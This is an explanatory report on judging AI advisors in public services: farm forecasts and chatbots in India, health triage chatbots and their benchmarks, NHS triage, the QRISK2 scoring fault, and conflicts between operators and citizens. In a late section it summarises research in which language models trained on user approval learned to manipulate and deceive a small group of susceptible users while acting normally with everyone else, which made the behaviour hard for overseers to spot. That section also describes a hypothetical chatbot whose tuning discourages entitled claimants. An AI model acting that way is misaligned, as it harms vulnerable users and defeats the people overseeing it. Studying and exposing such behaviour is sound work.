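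None of this shows how the new block forecasts performed, because the Kerala date and the seasonal total are separate products. Farmers cannot choose a sowing date from either. IMD does not appear to have published a comparison of the block forecasts with the rain that fell, although its gauges collect the data it would need. Meanwhile, the audience for AI-based weather advice has grown, reaching about 52.8 million farmers by August, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026).

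### If the forecast had been wrong

Suppose the 2025 messages had told farmers to expect continuous rain in early June, just before the pause. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, Arun Shanker, a plant scientist at a government institute for dryland farming, says that predicting the rains too early can lead to dead seedlings, the expense of sowing again and lost time in the season. If one recipient in twenty had sown too soon, nearly two million farmers would have needed new seed at about the same time, and local shops might have run out.

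The designers limited this risk in two ways. They left out regions where dry spells often follow the first rains or where the start of the rains varies greatly over short distances. This made errors rarer, but some of the farmers facing the hardest decisions got no forecast. The designers also sent probabilities instead of telling people when to sow.

An example with invented figures in rupees shows why probabilities help. Two farmers can sow now or wait. If the rains continue, sowing now earns each farmer 4,000 more than waiting. If the rains stop, the farmer with a well loses 2,000 and the farmer without one loses 12,000. Sowing now pays on average when the chance that the rains will continue exceeds the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss.

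| | Farmer with a well | Farmer without a well |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the rains continue | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss if they stop | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Chance of rain needed before sowing | 33% | 75% |
| Average result of sowing at a 60% chance | +1,600 | −2,400 |

If the true chance is 60%, the two farmers lose an average of 400 each when told to "sow now" and gain nothing when told to "wait". If both are told the chance is 60%, the first sows, the second waits, and they gain an average of 800 each. The ministry could not have written the right instruction for each farmer because it didn't know who had a well, savings or a relative with a salary. Aitken and colleagues prove more generally that people do at least as well with accurate probabilities as with any single message based on those probabilities.

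Giving farmers probabilities also makes their mistakes less correlated. With a forecast of 60%, some farmers sow and others wait, so no outcome ruins everyone. With a forecast of 95%, nearly all of them would still make the same choice.

This assumes that people understand the probabilities. Precision Development tested several rounds of wording with farmers because comprehension varies with the phrasing. A farmer who reads a "60%" chance of rain as "yes" will treat the forecast as an instruction. Probabilities also shift responsibility for the decision to the farmer, and a single season cannot show that a 60% forecast was wrong. Checking the forecaster requires a long record of such forecasts, to see whether rain followed about 60% of them.

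### Chatbots for farmers

India's farm chatbots answer whatever people ask, which makes them more useful than forecasts sent by text message but harder to test. Each text contains a single forecast, which experts can check before it goes out.

Kisan e-Mitra, launched in 2023, answers spoken questions in 11 regional languages. The Press Information Bureau says it covers the government's income support payments, farm credit cards and crop insurance. It is therefore closer to GOV.UK Chat than to an agricultural adviser, and the harm it is most likely to cause is a missed payment. By February 2026 it had answered more than 9.5 million questions and was receiving over 8,000 a day, according to the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives* (2026).

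Bharat-VISTAAR, which began in February 2026, also advises on farming itself. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the Indian government's policy institute, NITI Aayog, lists its sources as the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, IMD and state agriculture departments. The service covers crops, pests, soil, weather, market prices and government schemes. Farmers can use an app, a website or a telephone line that works without a smartphone. The first phase supports only Hindi and English, with regional languages to follow, so many farmers who can ask Kisan e-Mitra about a subsidy in their own language cannot yet ask Bharat-VISTAAR about a pest.

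NITI Aayog counts more than 140 million farmers as connected, but that figure is an ambition, and the same page lists only 110 million land-owning farmers in the country. IndiAgri reports that by August the chatbot had reached just over 300,000 farmers, about 0.2% of 140 million, and handled 7.2 million queries. More than 170 times as many farmers had received a weather message as had used the chatbot. Its users averaged roughly 24 queries each, compared with about two for early users of GOV.UK Chat. Indian farmers may find their service more useful, or the ministry may count every turn of a conversation as a query and leave unregistered callers out of its count of farmers.

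Farmer.Chat comes from Digital Green, a nonprofit that previously taught farming methods through videos made with farmers. It works in India and several African countries, in languages including Hindi, Swahili and Amharic. It retrieves its answers from a selected library of farming documents and video transcripts. Singh and colleagues, in *Farmer.Chat* (2024), counted more than 15,000 farmers and 300,000 queries in four countries. Their evaluation combined usage data with farmers' accounts, which are better evidence that farmers valued the answers than that the answers improved harvests.

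The official figures for the Indian services also measure use. In February, members of parliament asked whether the government had assessed how its digital projects affected productivity and income. The ministry replied that it consistently evaluates outcomes, but for Kisan e-Mitra it gave only the number of languages and queries. In August, the minister told parliament that no specific assessment had comprehensively evaluated AI's impact in the sector. Neither reply included the share of answers that were correct.

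A test of accuracy would have to check how farmers apply an answer as well as what it says. Suppose a pesticide label gives a dose of 400 millilitres per acre, mixed into 200 litres of water. A farmer with a 15-litre backpack sprayer needs 30 millilitres per tank. If the chatbot repeats "400 millilitres" and the farmer pours that into one tank, the spray will be about 13 times too strong. The answer matches its source, so it would pass a groundedness check like the one GDS uses. Testers would find the danger only by asking farmers to show how much they would measure out.

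On a telephone line, the software also has to recognise the question, and the farmer has to hear the number correctly. Mistaking "fifteen" for "fifty" more than triples a dose. *MEGA* (Ahuja et al., 2023) found that the language models of the time did much worse in many less widely written languages than in English. Current models are far better, but an average score across languages could still hide poor performance in one of them. An operator could put the same thousand questions to the service in every language it offers and publish the results for each language.

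An AI advisor can lack local knowledge whatever language it uses. NITI Aayog cites researchers' warnings that many AI models are trained on data from industrial farms and work less well where farmers mix crops and depend on rain. Having the model retrieve Indian research helps, but it may still rely on its training when the documents don't cover a farmer's combination of crops.

More than 10,000 extension workers, who visit farms to give advice, use India's National Pest Surveillance System to identify pests from photographs. A worker who has seen the field can reject a diagnosis that doesn't fit, but few people who call a helpline have anyone to do that for them.

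### When everyone follows good advice

A recommendation can be right for each farmer and still leave farmers as a group worse off. Suppose an advisor recommends a better way to grow onions, output rises by 10%, and the extra onions push the price down by 20%. Revenue then falls by 12% (1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88). With 10% more output, revenue falls whenever the price drops by more than about 9%.

A farmer who ignores the advice does even worse, because the harvest is unchanged and the lower price cuts revenue by the full 20%. So each farmer has a reason to follow the advice, even though all of them would earn more if nobody did. Firms face the same problem with the hiring algorithm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. But everyone who buys onions, including poor families, gains part of what farmers lose, so a government could reasonably accept the loss. An advisor that presents itself as serving farmers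 should at least account for that loss.

Prices fall most for perishable crops that farmers sell locally in the same few weeks. They fall less where the government buys at a guaranteed price or where extra output replaces imports. News On AIR's *Govt preparing for possible El Niño impact on monsoons* (June 2026) reported that India's government had advised states to promote pulses, coarse grains and oilseeds because they need less water. India imports large amounts of pulses and vegetable oil, so the extra harvest might have lowered prices only a little. Advice to plant tomatoes would have been riskier because they spoil quickly.

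Economists have measured such effects in related cases, though none involved an AI advisor. In *Sell Low and Buy High* (2019), Burke, Bergquist and Miguel offered Kenyan farmers loans to store maize after the harvest and sell it later at a higher price. The researchers varied how many farmers in each area received an offer. Where many did, local prices varied less over the season, which changed how much each borrower gained. A trial that gives advice to a few scattered farmers can therefore overestimate what they would earn if everyone received it.

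Forecasts can also affect people who never receive them. Rosenzweig and Udry, in *Rainfall Forecasts, Weather, and Wages over the Agricultural Production Cycle* (2014), studied Indian wages between 2005 and 2010. When IMD forecast a good monsoon, fewer workers left their villages to look for work elsewhere, and wages at planting time fell. If the rains were then poor, too many workers competed for too few harvest jobs. The forecasts put workers in better places on average, but forecast errors made wages less stable. Much of that instability falls on landless labourers, whom a survey of farmers who received messages would miss.

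Shared information can have the opposite effect when it helps people spread out. Robert Jensen found in *The Digital Provide* (2007) that once fishermen in Kerala had mobile phones, they could call several markets and take their catch where buyers were short of fish. Their profits rose by about 8%, consumer prices fell by about 4%, and they stopped throwing away unsold fish. An advisor that lists prices in several markets may have a similar effect, but one that recommends the same market to every caller could quickly oversupply it.

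### Waiting for the harvest

An Indian farmer who sows in June or July usually harvests between September and November. If an AI advisor recommends an unsuitable seed in June, it may keep recommending that seed all season before any harvest shows the mistake. The farmer can choose a different seed only the following June.

By then the cause may be hard to identify. If a poor choice of seed had cut yields by 10% in 2026, when June rainfall was a third below normal, most farmers would have blamed the weather. Some mistakes in farming advice show much sooner than others, as the typical cases in the table illustrate.

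| Advice | First sign of a mistake | What else the farmer might blame |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticide dose | Scorched leaves or surviving pests, within days or weeks | A fake or diluted product |
| Sowing date | Dead seedlings, within weeks | A freak dry spell |
| Seed variety | A poor harvest, after three to five months | Rain, soil or pests |
| Which crop to grow | A low price, after the harvest | Traders or ordinary price swings |
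| Eligibility for a scheme | Often none | Nothing, because the farmer believes the answer |

Aitken and colleagues prove that one season's yields and profits, even if perfectly recorded, cannot in general show whether a forecast was worth having. A farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely may sensibly buy a hardy seed with a lower yield. If it rains, the farmer will harvest less than a neighbour, but the decision was still a good one, just as insurance can be worth buying in a year without a fire.

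They propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions. Surveyors can do this within weeks, and factors unrelated to the forecast affect decisions less than yields. By that standard, the 31–52% who changed their plans are good evidence that the messages had value. But this argument assumes that farmers understand the forecast correctly, and it works best when experts have already checked the forecast's probabilities against actual rainfall. A persuasive chatbot with bad advice would also change many people's decisions, so a high rate of compliance with a service like Bharat-VISTAAR shows how much it influences farmers but not whether that influence is good or harmful.

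Unlike most farm advice, rain forecasts can be checked within weeks, using rain gauges. Advice about seed or soil takes several seasons to evaluate, and the service may change before then. India replaced its monsoon forecasting system after one season. If an operator changes a chatbot's model every year, no version will be in use long enough to be evaluated over two harvests.

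## Health triage by one system

Bad medical advice can cause harm within hours, much sooner than bad advice about seed, but the service that gave it may never find out. *Triage* means sorting people by how urgently they need care. A nurse does this in an emergency department, and a chatbot does it whenever someone describes a symptom and asks what to do. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. People also ask about their own symptoms more often in the evening and at night, when most doctors' offices are closed and a chatbot may be the only advisor available.

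### Setting the threshold

Symptoms seldom show for certain how ill someone is, so the people who run a triage service have to set a *threshold* for how much danger justifies a trip to hospital. With a low threshold, the service sends nearly everyone with chest pain to an emergency department, including many with indigestion. With a high threshold, it spares those people the trip but misses some heart attacks. *Under-triage* means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* means rating it as more urgent.

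*Sensitivity* is the share of real emergencies that the service sends to emergency care. *Specificity* is the share of non-emergencies that it does not send there. Moving the threshold raises one and lowers the other, but a better model or better information from the patient can raise both.

Suppose a national service handles 20 million contacts a year and 2% of them are emergencies. That makes 400,000 emergencies and 19.6 million other cases.

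| Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies missed | People sent needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 20,000 | 1,960,000 |
| 93% | 90% | 28,000 | 1,960,000 |
| 95% | 88% | 20,000 | 2,352,000 |

If sensitivity falls by two points, the system misses 8,000 more emergencies. The same drop in specificity sends 392,000 more people for care they do not need, 49 times as many, because there are 49 non-emergencies for every emergency. A lower threshold that gains one point of sensitivity and loses one point of specificity is therefore worthwhile only if a missed emergency does more than 49 times as much harm as a needless trip. A missed heart attack probably does. But needless trips can also hurt other patients, since crowded emergency departments delay everyone's care.

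The service would notice the loss of specificity almost at once. In the first row, the service sends about 6,400 people a day to emergency care. A two-point loss of specificity adds nearly 1,100 a day (17%), while chance typically moves the daily figure by about 75. Hospital staff would also see the extra patients and could complain about them.

A two-point loss of sensitivity removes about 22 people a day from the same figure, far too few to stand out. A manager who spotted the change would see slightly less pressure on hospitals and might welcome it. The people wrongly told to rest at home do not appear in any count until they get worse. They may then call an ambulance, but the crew has no particular reason to ask what a chatbot told them two days earlier, and others recover without learning they were in danger.

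Local clinics and telephone nurses all use slightly different thresholds for sending patients to hospital, but a single national service applies one threshold to everyone. The right threshold depends partly on values, because a needless trip costs a day's wages for someone who lives far from a hospital and little for someone who lives beside one. An operator could also raise the threshold to relieve crowded hospitals. If patients came to harm as a result, that would be an alignment failure, but it would look like a success in the daily figures.

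### How one instruction moved the threshold

An operator can also move the threshold by accident. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models 269 messages from 123 cases in which a patient's symptoms are revealed in stages. Each model answered once with only the patient's words and once with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The table shows four of the models. "Missed care" is the share of cases needing a professional in which the answer did not recommend one. "Needless care" is the share of other cases in which the answer recommended one.

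| Model | Missed care, no instruction | Missed care, with instruction | Needless care, no instruction | Needless care, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 47.3% | 7.5% | 16.3% | 43.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2% | 17.8% | 61.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 5.5% | 43.1% | 56.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 78.8% | 63.7% | 6.5% | 14.6% |

The same short instruction made Mistral's model recommend care far more often and Anthropic's Claude Haiku recommend it less often. With the instruction, Mistral's model chose the right action 62% of the time and Claude Haiku 64%. Operators sometimes change models, as the Government Digital Service did with GOV.UK Chat. An operator that looked only at accuracy might switch from Mistral's model to Claude Haiku and more than double the share of people wrongly told they could manage without a professional.

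The models also tended to make recommendations before they had enough information. When they should have asked a question first, only 33.5% of the answers given with the instruction did so. One user wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT advised sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and ended with the questions it should have asked first, though a dizzy person might not read that far.

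The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the answers, although human reviewers checked samples of its classifications and mostly agreed. Only 51 of the messages were urgent. A length limit may have cut off some answers before they reached a recommendation, and developers have since released newer models. Even with these limitations, it is not safe to assume that a new prompt or model leaves the threshold unchanged.

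### Counting missed emergencies

The most widely reported test of a consumer health chatbot was of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), physicians wrote 60 scenarios in 21 specialties, and three of them agreed on how urgent each was. The researchers ran every scenario under 16 conditions, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms, producing 960 answers. The chatbot recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but advised less urgent care than needed in more than half of the cases that physicians had classed as emergencies. Its suicide-risk alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described a specific plan.

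The evidence behind the figure for emergencies is much weaker than it sounds. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) traced the figure to 33 misses in 64 answers about four scenarios, two describing asthma attacks and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma scenarios accounted for 28 of the misses, and a physician who reviewed the asthma scenarios for the study did not agree that they were clear emergencies.

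Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tested six other models on the four scenarios in several formats. In the original format, which made the chatbot choose one of four letters and barred it from asking questions, the six models under-triaged 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the scenarios as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter. Every under-triaged free answer recommended seeing a doctor soon, often the same day, and many also told the patient when to go straight to hospital.

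In an earlier experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. Three models chose the emergency option for an asthma case in at most 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. Because the models produced a new answer in each format, the results do not show how much of the difference came from the advice itself and how much from the scoring.

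Before comparing two versions of a triage service, an operator has to settle the format and decide how to score an answer such as "be seen today, and go to hospital if your ketones are high". That may be good advice for a patient with a ketone meter, but someone without one needs to know what to do instead.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found fewer missed emergencies. They wrote 112 psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency and gave each to 15 chatbots in a long message containing every relevant fact. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, but each time still advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. In 97% of all their mistakes, they overstated the urgency. They correctly triaged only about 20% of cases that needed an assessment within a week.

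The 95% confidence interval for the 5.5% figure runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. If psychiatric cases were typical of the 400,000 emergencies in the earlier example, the chatbots could miss between about 7,000 and 64,000 a year. The chatbots rated their own confidence as high in all 23 misses, so an operator could not have caught these errors by passing low-confidence answers to a nurse.

Doctors often disagree about urgency. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that two clinicians rating the same case chose the same urgency level 63% of the time. A national operator still has to pick one standard, and should publish it, because otherwise outsiders can't tell a mistaken answer from a disputed one.

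### What patients do with the answer

All these tests measure a model working from a written case. A real patient has to decide what to mention, understand the reply and act on it. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has the key facts, patients supply those facts 80% of the time, and 80% of those who get good advice follow it. If all three are necessary, 61% of patients end up doing the right thing. Raising the model's accuracy to 99% would increase that to just 63%.

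An Oxford-led study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), measured this gap directly. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally turn to at home.

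Working alone from the full scenarios, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using those models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people who used their ordinary sources. Many participants left out necessary details, and when a model listed several possible conditions, they often settled on the wrong one. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

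Accuracy fell much more in conversation for naming the condition than for choosing the action, partly because the models were already poor at triage. The models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably do better on the written cases, but it is less clear that people would tell them more. The participants were also acting out an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or panic. When the researchers replaced the participants with software that simulated patients, the results did not predict how real people would do, so an operator can't rely on such simulations to test a national service.

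The comparison group had search engines and the NHS website, so they lose little if a chatbot does no better. The study does not show how much the same chatbot would help people who have no other source of health information, and who may also find it harder to describe their symptoms in writing.

### When a clinician reads the advice

Another way to use a model is to give its advice to a health worker. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reads the notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the clinician has to look at a warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits, and independent physicians looked for mistakes in the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic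 errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The researchers estimated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. Several of them worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

Fewer recorded errors did not lead to a measurable gain in patients' health. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe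 and the clinicians' decisions as better.

Most people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a trial this large had only about 200 treatment failures to compare. Chance could produce a gap of about half a percentage point between the groups, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm. An operator that monitored only patients' health would have the same trouble detecting a small change in quality.

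Penda also had to choose a threshold for showing warnings. Korom and colleagues report that when the threshold was too low, the excess warnings were immediately obvious and clinicians could start to ignore them. Early versions showed red for gaps in a patient's history that the clinics had no time to fill, and Penda relaxed the rule. Clinicians could report needless warnings because they saw each one and knew the patient. Missing warnings are harder to report because clinicians never see them. Finding them takes a separate review of the records, like the one independent physicians carried out for the study.

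### Public triage services in late 2026

England's National Health Service (NHS) is adding AI triage to the NHS App, which patients already use to book appointments and order prescriptions. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes how the first pilot worked at Wealden Ridge, a general practice in Sussex. Patients answered questions that changed with their replies, and could add photographs. The software wrote a summary, a clinician reviewed it, and the practice then phoned or texted the patient. The next stage is due to cover more than 200,000 patients in London by the middle of 2027, and the NHS plans to offer the tool to every user of the app by April 2028.

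The national version may rely less on clinicians than the pilot. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* describes a tool that either passes information to a clinician or directs patients to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care. If the second route skips the clinician's review, a good result from the pilot is little evidence of how well that route works. The patients most at risk would be those sent to self-care, since nobody would be expecting them.

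The main published result is that 29% fewer people were queuing on the telephone. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026) notes that nobody has independently published the figure. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* adds that NHS England has not disclosed how many patients used the tool, whether they simply moved from the telephone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. NHS England also reports that patients were as satisfied as before. Neither measure would reveal missed emergencies, because wrongly telling people to stay at home also shortens the queue, and patients can be satisfied with false reassurance.

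The pilot was probably too small to measure sensitivity in any case. The practice has 23,000 patients. If each used the tool once a year and 2% of contacts were emergencies, there would be 460 emergencies, and a sensitivity of 95% could be estimated only to within about two percentage points either way. With 200,000 patients, there would be 4,000 emergencies and the margin would be about 0.7 points. The London stage could therefore detect the two-point loss in the earlier example before the whole country has the tool, provided the NHS follows up people sent home.

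Patients can still telephone or visit their practice, and many will probably want to. In a Health Foundation survey cited by Pulse, 49% of respondents were willing to use the new feature. English practices also use several other triage products. Digital Health's *AI tool allows a million patients to book appointments via NHS App* reports that Smart Triage covers about three million patients. About 1,000 practices use a rival called PATCHS, whose AI warns staff when a patient's online form seems to describe an emergency. ISRCTN, a register of clinical studies, lists that AI as a Class I (low-risk) medical device. If the national tool displaces these products, England will have less duplication but also fewer systems to compare the national tool with.

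An older service, NHS 111 online, is the web version of the 111 telephone line for urgent problems. Both use NHS Pathways, a fixed set of questions and rules that some ambulance services also use for emergency calls. Because the rules are fixed, testers get the same result each time they follow a path. But someone who doubts the website's advice and rings 111 may be asked much the same questions and get the same wrong answer. NHS England publishes monthly figures on where the telephone line sends its callers. A rise in unnecessary referrals to urgent care would appear in these figures, but they do not show how many people told to stay at home were seriously ill.

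India's national telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, uses software to advise doctors rather than patients. A patient, often sitting with a health worker in a village clinic, talks to a doctor elsewhere by video. A decision-support tool collects the symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses to the doctor. The government reports hundreds of millions of consultations, but it does not appear to have published how often the suggestions were wrong or how often doctors rejected them. Both figures would be more useful for judging safety than the number of consultations.

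### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

QRISK2, a medical calculator shared across British general practice, went wrong for years before anyone stopped it. It estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Official guidance recommended considering statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose risk was at least 20%, and in 2014 it lowered that threshold to 10%. An error of two percentage points makes little difference to someone whose true risk is 4%, but it can determine whether someone near the threshold is offered treatment.

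Thousands of practices used the QRISK2 calculator inside SystmOne, TPP's patient records system. The calculator took medical conditions in one set of codes, called Read 2, while SystmOne stored them in another, CTV3. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some codes were missing before TPP added the calculator, and that further mistakes occurred in translating between the two sets. The formula was sound, but it sometimes used an incomplete or incorrect patient history.

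The scores may have been wrong from 2009 until 2016. Geddes (2016) explains in *QRISK2 review process*, a letter to practices, that the fault appeared only when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record or used the scores to search for patients. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details got the right answer, as did anyone who used the separate online version. A doctor could therefore have exposed the error by comparing a patient's automatic score with one calculated from typed-in details. But the automatic version existed to save doctors that work, and a wrong score of 8% could look as plausible as a correct score of 11%.

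TPP identified the coding errors in April 2016. Geddes does not explain what prompted the discovery. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, had the calculator disabled in May, and doctors who opened it saw a message directing them to the online version. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that the regulator would also look into whether the tool should have stayed active so long and whether other SystmOne tools had similar faults. By 9 June TPP had corrected the codes, and the MHRA (2016) announced that the problem was fixed and the overall risk to patients was low.

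The next day TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. The company expected that most scores had changed too little to affect treatment. Practices still had to go through the list. Some patients had gone without a drug that might have prevented a heart attack, and others had taken one they may not have needed.

To find these patients, TPP recalculated scores from its records and sent each practice a report that sorted people into four groups. Doctors were to start with patients who were not taking statins and either had a score that had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, or had a condition that called for statins whatever their score. The next group were not taking statins and had scores that had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%. The third group were taking statins although their new score was below 10%, and the fourth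 had untreated high blood pressure and a new score of at least 20%.

Some patients had since moved to practices that used different software. The Health and Social Care Information Centre, which then managed NHS data, traced them and sent their new doctors each patient's NHS number, old score and new score. This was possible because the old score was in the record and the NHS number stayed the same when a patient moved. The triage tool in the NHS App could keep equivalent records, but an anonymous chatbot that saves no conversations could not.

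The tracing still left gaps. Pulse reported that the first lists went back only to October 2015, although the error dated from 2009. The new scores also used each patient's current age and health, so a higher score in 2016 did not prove that the earlier one had been wrong. The calculator could not give a correct score for people already taking statins, because it relied on a cholesterol reading that the drug had lowered. Geddes's letter advised doctors to tell these patients that their untreated risk was unknown, and to let them choose whether to stay on the drug or try a period without it.

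## Whose instructions the advisor follows

Nobody gained from QRISK2's wrong scores, so once TPP found the fault, the company, the regulator and the doctors all wanted it fixed. But a wrong answer from an official advisor may save the operator money or spare a minister embarrassment, which gives the people who could correct it a reason to leave it alone.

### Developer, operator and citizen

When someone asks the advisor how to renew a passport, everyone involved wants the same answer. The citizen gets the passport, the agency avoids a phone call and the developer keeps a satisfied customer. Their interests conflict when a good answer would leave one of them worse off. A claimant wants every payment the law allows, while the agency must stay within its budget. A developer that depends on government contracts may hesitate to object when an agency's instructions harm users. Citizens also disagree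 with one another, because taxpayers who claim nothing may want the advisor to discourage weak claims.

Developers write rules for such conflicts. Anthropic, whose model Claude is used by GOV.UK Chat, published a constitution in January 2026 describing how it wants Claude to behave. Under it, operators may restrict what Claude discusses without giving a reason, but they may not turn it against the people who use it. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude is supposed to tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. That would rule out an instruction to deny that a benefit exists. It offers less protection against an instruction such as "do not encourage speculative claims", which sounds prudent but could still keep thousands of entitled people from applying.

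On America.gov, several bodies share the role of operator. A White House team built the site, and the General Services Administration runs it. A bad answer about vaccines might come from the health department's page, the White House team's instructions or a private company's model. A citizen who complains to one of these organizations may hear that another is responsible.

### Claims that cost the agency money

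Suppose a woman loses her personal independence payment, a disability benefit, and asks GOV.UK Chat how to challenge the decision. She normally has a month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider, and if it still refuses, she can appeal to an independent tribunal. Ministry of Justice figures have shown claimants winning roughly two-thirds of these appeals at a hearing. A chatbot could explain how to ask the department to reconsider but leave out the deadline, the tribunal and the success rate. Every sentence of its answer would match an official page, but she might well give up if the department refused again.

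This case is hypothetical. Apparently nobody has caught an official chatbot steering people away from appeals, and no operator has published a test for it. The conflict of interest is real, though, because appeals take up government staff time and often make the government pay money it had hoped to keep. The Government Digital Service has some distance from the dispute because it doesn't decide benefit claims, but a benefits agency with its own chatbot would have none. As a precaution, every answer about a refused claim could be required to give the deadline and name the independent body.

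An agency can also slant the advisor's answers without meaning to. Suppose it tries two system prompts and keeps the one that leads to fewer telephone calls. Suppose also that 1,000 people ask about a benefit under each prompt, and 600 in each group are entitled to it.

| | Prompt A explains how to apply | Prompt B stresses penalties for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people who apply | 500 | 300 |
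| Calls for help with the form | 150 | 90 |

Prompt B cuts calls by 40%, so the agency adopts it, and another 200 people go without money they are entitled to. If the agency or its supplier trained the model to reduce calls, the model might develop the same discouraging tone without any written instruction for an inspector to find.

This too is hypothetical for government advisors, but researchers have produced a similar effect in an experiment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when they were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. The models were small by current standards, and none of the users were real people. Still, if 2% of a real system's users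 were vulnerable in this way, an overseer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

### When the official page is wrong

Official sources do contain mistakes. Richmond lost six months of his annuity partly because of an outdated government form. That was an oversight, but officials can also change a page on purpose. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on autism and vaccines, which had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The new version called that claim not evidence-based, on the ground that studies had not ruled out a link. No study can rule out every conceivable link, but large studies have found none. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children, for example, found no higher rate of autism among those who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

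Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told The New York Times that he had ordered the change himself. *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found that he was still making false, misleading or baseless claims about autism and vaccination the following August. His department oversees the CDC, which America.gov cites in its health answers.

On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy told a summit that AI could offer patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". The next day, Gounder (2026), an infectious disease specialist and CBS News medical correspondent, published the results of putting 37 questions to the site about autism, vaccines and other subjects. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* reported that it got some things right and others wrong. Deliberately choosing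 contested subjects helps find faults but gives a poor estimate of how common those faults are. Even a perfect score on 37 questions chosen at random would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 8%.

A physician and a groundedness check could also grade the same answer differently. If the chatbot accurately repeats the CDC's autism page, its answer passes the check, but a doctor who knows the studies would call it misleading. The model was probably trained on those studies, but following an instruction to use only official sources means setting them aside.

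Letting the model overrule official pages would create another problem by shifting authority from officials, whom voters can at least indirectly remove, to the private company that trains the model. For questions about payment rates or deadlines, the official page is usually the better guide. For disputed factual questions, the chatbot could attribute the claim to the CDC, give the date of the page and mention any other official page that disagrees. A parent would then know whose claim it was, which is less useful than a correct answer but better than hearing the claim as settled fact.

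Official records can also help keep an advisor's answers accurate. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, asked America.gov about President Trump's claim that the United States was requiring 72 "jabs" for children. The chatbot drew on CDC material to explain that the country had no such requirement. But a government that disliked an answer could edit the official page instead of the chatbot, and comparing the new answer with the page would show no discrepancy.

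### Two days of changing answers

America.gov's answers to political questions changed several times in its first two days. The table gives the order, in US Eastern time.

| When | What users received |
|---|---|
| 29 September, around the launch | Answers that contradicted Trump on the 2020 election, climate change and grocery prices |
| While Trump was still speaking | Refusals on the election, his impeachment and his felony convictions |
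| That afternoon | A refusal on grocery prices |
| That evening | Answers to such questions again |
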